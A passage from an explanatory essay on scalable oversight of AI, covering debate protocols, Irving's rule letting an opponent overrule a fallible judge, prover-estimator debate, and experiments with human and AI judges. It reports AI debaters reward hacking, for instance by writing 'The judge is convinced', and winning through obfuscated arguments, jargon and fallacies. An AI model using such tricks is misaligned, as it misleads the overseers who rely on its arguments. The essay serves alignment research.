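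He also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging whatever produced it. When the engineer reviews a colleague's code, she usually has good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. She may have much less reason to believe this about an AI system, so she has to rely more on the code itself. Researchers can supply some of the missing evidence by studying how the system behaves on tasks where people can check the answers and by examining its internal workings.

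Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, so people should be able to judge it well enough to hand a lot of it to AI systems. Those systems could then run many experiments on better ways to judge the harder, more philosophical work. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, because experiments on today's AI systems give only indirect evidence of how a more capable system will behave once it is released. Deciding how much the experiments reveal about that behavior is itself a fuzzy task. Carlsmith accepts that estimating risk from experimental results takes some of this harder thinking, but he is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of it themselves for AI systems about as good at alignment research as the best human experts.

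## Can a procedure tolerate a human judge who is sometimes wrong?

A person who can't judge a long piece of AI-written research may still be able to judge one step of it. Some proposals therefore keep a person as the last check but give her much less to decide, and try to arrange the work so that her remaining mistakes do little harm. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that would let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided.

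The best-known method is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person decides which has won. If a lie is harder to defend than to expose, honest arguments should win even when the person knows much less than either system.

In some versions, the debaters narrow their disagreement until the person has only one small question to settle. Suppose an AI system called Alice claims that the shop should have charged £51,200 for last month's 1,024 orders, and another called Bob disputes this. Alice must give separate totals for the first 512 orders and the last 512, and Bob must say which is wrong. They repeat this with the half that Bob picks. After ten rounds they are arguing about the price of one order, and the engineer works out that price from the price list.

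If Alice's first total was false, at least one of the two smaller totals must be false too, and Bob can keep choosing the false figure until only one order is left. If Alice was right and stays honest, Bob ends at a true figure whichever halves he picks. The engineer therefore has to check only one price to settle a question about 1,024 orders, and twenty rounds would be enough for a million. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate even when the question is complex. But the less she inspects, the more the result depends on each answer. If the engineer would misjudge even one of the 1,024 orders, Bob can steer the debate to that order and beat an honest Alice.

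### Asking again

Some of the engineer's mistakes are easy to remove. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) describes the human judge as a function *H* that takes a question and returns a distribution over answers, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. If the engineer gets the price of an order right 90% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will be right about 99.1% of the time. But as with Condorcet's voters, the majority is less likely to be right than a single answer on a question she usually gets wrong, such as one that depends on a tax rule she misunderstands.

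Much of the mathematical work on debate does not address the judge's systematic errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) allows the judge's answers to be partly random, while *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the judge one fixed answer to each question. Both papers measure the result against human judgement. A proof that debate works in such a model shows that debate reproduces the conclusion of a much longer consultation with the same person, including any systematic errors.

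### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), wanted a procedure that could tolerate systematic errors. He starts with a procedure that would give safe answers if the human made no mistakes, or only random ones. It would take far too long to carry out in full, so the debate skips most of the steps. He then assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, though nobody has to know which ones.

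He changes the rules of the debate to match. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may now choose a set of questions and replace the human's answers to them with any others, as long as the set makes up no more than a fraction ε of μ. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if some argument for the claim survives every such set of replacements.

Bob may overrule the judge even though he is a debater who wants to win. One set of questions he may choose contains exactly those she gets wrong, and he may replace her answers with the right ones, which defeats any false claim that relies on her mistakes. So if the assumption about her error rate holds, the rule keeps out false claims without anyone having to find her mistakes.

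The drawback is that some true claims also lose. Suppose Alice claims that at least 95% of 10,000 orders had the right price. If ε is 1% and every order counts equally, Bob may overrule the engineer on 100 orders.

| Orders with the right price | Orders the engineer would pass | After Bob overrules 100 | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,700 | 9,700 | 9,600 | True, and wins |
| 9,550 | 9,550 | 9,450 | True, but loses |
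| 9,450 | 9,550, because she misses 100 errors | 9,450 | False, and loses |

Without the new rule, the false claim in the last row would have won. The claim in the first row would win even if the engineer wrongly failed 100 good orders, because Bob could bring the count down only to 9,500. But if Alice claims that every order had the right price, and argues it order by order, Bob needs to overrule only one answer to defeat her claim. The rule therefore suits claims that leave room for some errors, which may exclude the claims the shop cares about most.

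Bob also can't, in practice, list every question on which to overrule the judge, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the argument begins. The organisers can ask Cliff whether to overrule the judge on any given question, resetting the copy each time so that its answers stay consistent. They can also try Cliff on questions drawn from μ to check that it doesn't overrule the judge on too many. Irving points out that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance about where the argument might go.

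### Which questions count

A judge's error rate depends on which questions she is asked. Irving distinguishes the *natural* distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the *induced* distribution, the questions debaters put to the judge after learning to argue well in training. Suppose the engineer would answer 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrongly, an error rate of 1%. If a debate produces 50 questions, all from those 100, she gets every one wrong.

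This would be an extraordinary coincidence if the debaters chose questions at random, but developers would train them to win. Training can find an AI judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a system that argued without an opponent developed tricks such as impersonation and writing "The judge is convinced".

Bob's right to overrule the judge doesn't fully solve this problem. If the 1% limit applies to the 50 questions in the debate, Bob can't overrule the judge on any of them, and a false claim may win. If it applies to the 10,000 ordinary questions, Bob can overrule the judge on all 50. The false claim then loses, but so will a true claim that depends on the same questions.

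The second choice is safer, but it requires developers to know the natural distribution, and they may not. They can always learn the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, but they have less reason to trust the human on it.

### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on Irving's proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions people want to ask have no known right answer. Irving gave two replies. The first was that more effort sometimes produces more accurate answers, so developers could give a sample of the questions to a team with more expertise and time, and see how often the ordinary judge disagrees with that team.

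This would work well for mistakes that come from haste or ignorance. If the team agreed with the engineer on all of 300 randomly chosen questions, the developers could be about 95% confident that she would disagree with the team on fewer than 1% of questions. Showing that the figure was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions. But like any comparison between reviewers, this would miss mistakes the team and the engineer shared. The sample must also come from μ, and Irving accepts that knowing μ is hard.

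Irving's second reply, which he says "isn't amazing", is for developers to raise ε until the method stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This gives them as much protection as they can get while keeping the method useful, which is better than choosing a smaller number for no reason. But it doesn't measure how often the human is wrong. If the method stopped being useful at 2% and the human's error rate was 5%, developers would set ε just under 2% and have no warning that false claims could get through.

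Dai also doubted that many true claims would survive. He imagined a judge who always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and a debate about whether one particular program will. Only a tiny fraction of all possible programs are relevant to that one, so Bob could overrule the judge on every relevant program. Alice would then lose unless Alice could prove the answer without the judge.

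The shop could have the same problem. If 0.5% of the engineer's ordinary questions are about tax and Bob may overrule 1%, he can overrule everything she says about tax. Irving's two replies don't address this. The shop could measure ε on tax questions alone, but it would then need to show that she is rarely wrong about tax. Error rates on one kind of question can be very high. In the holiday-system experiment, 79% of reviewers missed the negative-number flaw.

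In a related exchange with Dai, Irving suggested that a procedure could report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from those that people usually get right. He compared this to Newtonian physics, whose limits began to appear long before anyone had a better theory. People would get fewer answers but could trust them more. Irving accepted that this might not be enough for someone competing with a rival who had the missing answers.

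### When Bob can't find the mistake

Irving's result assumes debaters with unlimited ability. In practice, Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* reports that in earlier experiments at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or *obfuscated arguments*, whose flaws are very hard to find.

In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a version in which Bob estimates the probability that each step is true instead of having to name a false one. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is false. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound, so he can reject it without finding a false step.

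But if Bob had said 99.99%, the figure would have been 90%. Such a small change in the estimates would reverse the verdict, and no person could reliably tell whether a step deserves 99.9% or 99.99%. AISI notes that methods of this kind depend on *stability*, meaning that small changes in the inputs should not drastically change the outputs. In its agenda, AISI calls for testing this with people and lists prover-estimator debate as untested.

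### One good judge from three worse ones

In 2016 Christiano proposed *reliability amplification*, a way to build a dependable decision-maker from several less dependable ones. Suppose each judge has a 1% chance of being untrustworthy. If a long task needs 100 judges and any untrustworthy judge can ruin it, the chance of failure is about 63%. Christiano would use three judges for each decision. They discuss it, each proposes an answer, and each then votes for every answer they approve of.

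At least two of the three judges are untrustworthy about 0.03% of the time, and exactly one is untrustworthy about 2.9% of the time. If the group picked one of the three proposals at random, it would still go wrong about 1% of the time, so the benefit depends on whether the two good judges can recognise a bad answer. If they recognise it nine times in ten and the group otherwise picks at random, the group goes wrong about 0.13% of the time.

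Christiano's method doesn't protect a group against questions that most people get wrong. He assumes that a trustworthy judge is trustworthy on every question, so failures depend on which judges are chosen, and he treats questions that most judges get wrong as a separate problem. He also thinks the judges need roughly equal abilities, because one brilliant and malicious member could mislead the other two.

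### A ladder of verifiers

Another suggestion, from online discussions of AI alignment, is a ladder of verifiers. A person checks an AI system slightly more capable than she is, that system checks a slightly more capable one, and so on, so that no verifier has to judge anything far above its own level. The person who suggested this also warned that developers may not be able to make the steps small enough, and that deceiving a slightly weaker checker may be easier than detecting deception by a slightly stronger system.

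Small risks would also add up. Suppose a sound verifier has a 99% chance of ensuring that the next one is sound, and an unsound verifier always approves an unsound successor. After 50 steps, the last verifier is sound with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Hume's multiplication works in this case because no later verifier can repair an earlier failure.

Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this sort of nested oversight in 2025 using four games, including debate and a contest over hidden flaws in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest of the four success rates for a given gap in ability, but that all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

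Debate doesn't reliably help the AI systems that would have to judge on the lower steps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had several AI systems judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. The experiments on debate training are more encouraging, because a deliberately weakened AI judge that heard an extra rebuttal was nearly as accurate as a standard judge that heard one fewer speech.

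### People judging debates

Early experiments with human judges had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer.

Carro and colleagues also had 507 people judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Among those who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Consultancy made no real difference (51% before and 49% after). The debates clearly corrected more people than they misled, but the final accuracy was still poor. The 58% represents 53 correct answers from 92 people, and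 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

Carro and colleagues found that pooling judgements helped. When they combined several people's verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to the confident ones, the groups were right 65% of the time. Letting people confer first did not improve the result. Individuals who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same pool. A procedure could therefore ignore hesitant verdicts if it didn't need an answer to every question.

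Those debaters had no training in how to exploit a judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a debater tries to exploit one. AI systems argued over who committed the crime in four detective stories, and 369 people were asked to name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to facts introduced early on. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

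The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 points. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so less carefully chosen tricks might have a smaller effect. But nobody had trained the debaters against human judges, and such training might produce more effective tricks. Only 30% of the people who saw a manipulated debate could identify the side using the tricks, and they were less likely than the rest to choose that side.

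People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but each story used only one order, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

These results fit poorly with Irving's model, in which the human's answer depends only on the question. If the wording changes the answer, each wording counts as a separate question, and a debater who chooses the wording can look for one that the judge gets wrong.

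A judge can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Somebody who rejects a faulty proof because its author sounds evasive may accept the next one if its author sounds sincere. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of scalable oversight record whether a judge rejects a bad solution but not whether the judge found the flaw in it. They have published solutions in medicine, mathematics and other fields in which experts marked the errors, so that researchers can check both.

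In Liu and colleagues' study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The first group may have been better judges to begin with, but the gap suggests a way to help judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together to reduce a dispute to simpler points that a judge can verify, instead of competing to persuade her.

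Carro and colleagues' judges were still wrong 42% of the time after reading a debate. If people answered small questions that badly, Irving's rule would be useless, because a Bob who could overrule 42% of the answers would defeat almost any claim. But the engineer in the shop's debate only has to work out the price of one order, and she may well be right about that more than 99% of the time. It is much less clear whether debaters can reduce a question about the safety of an AI system to steps that easy.
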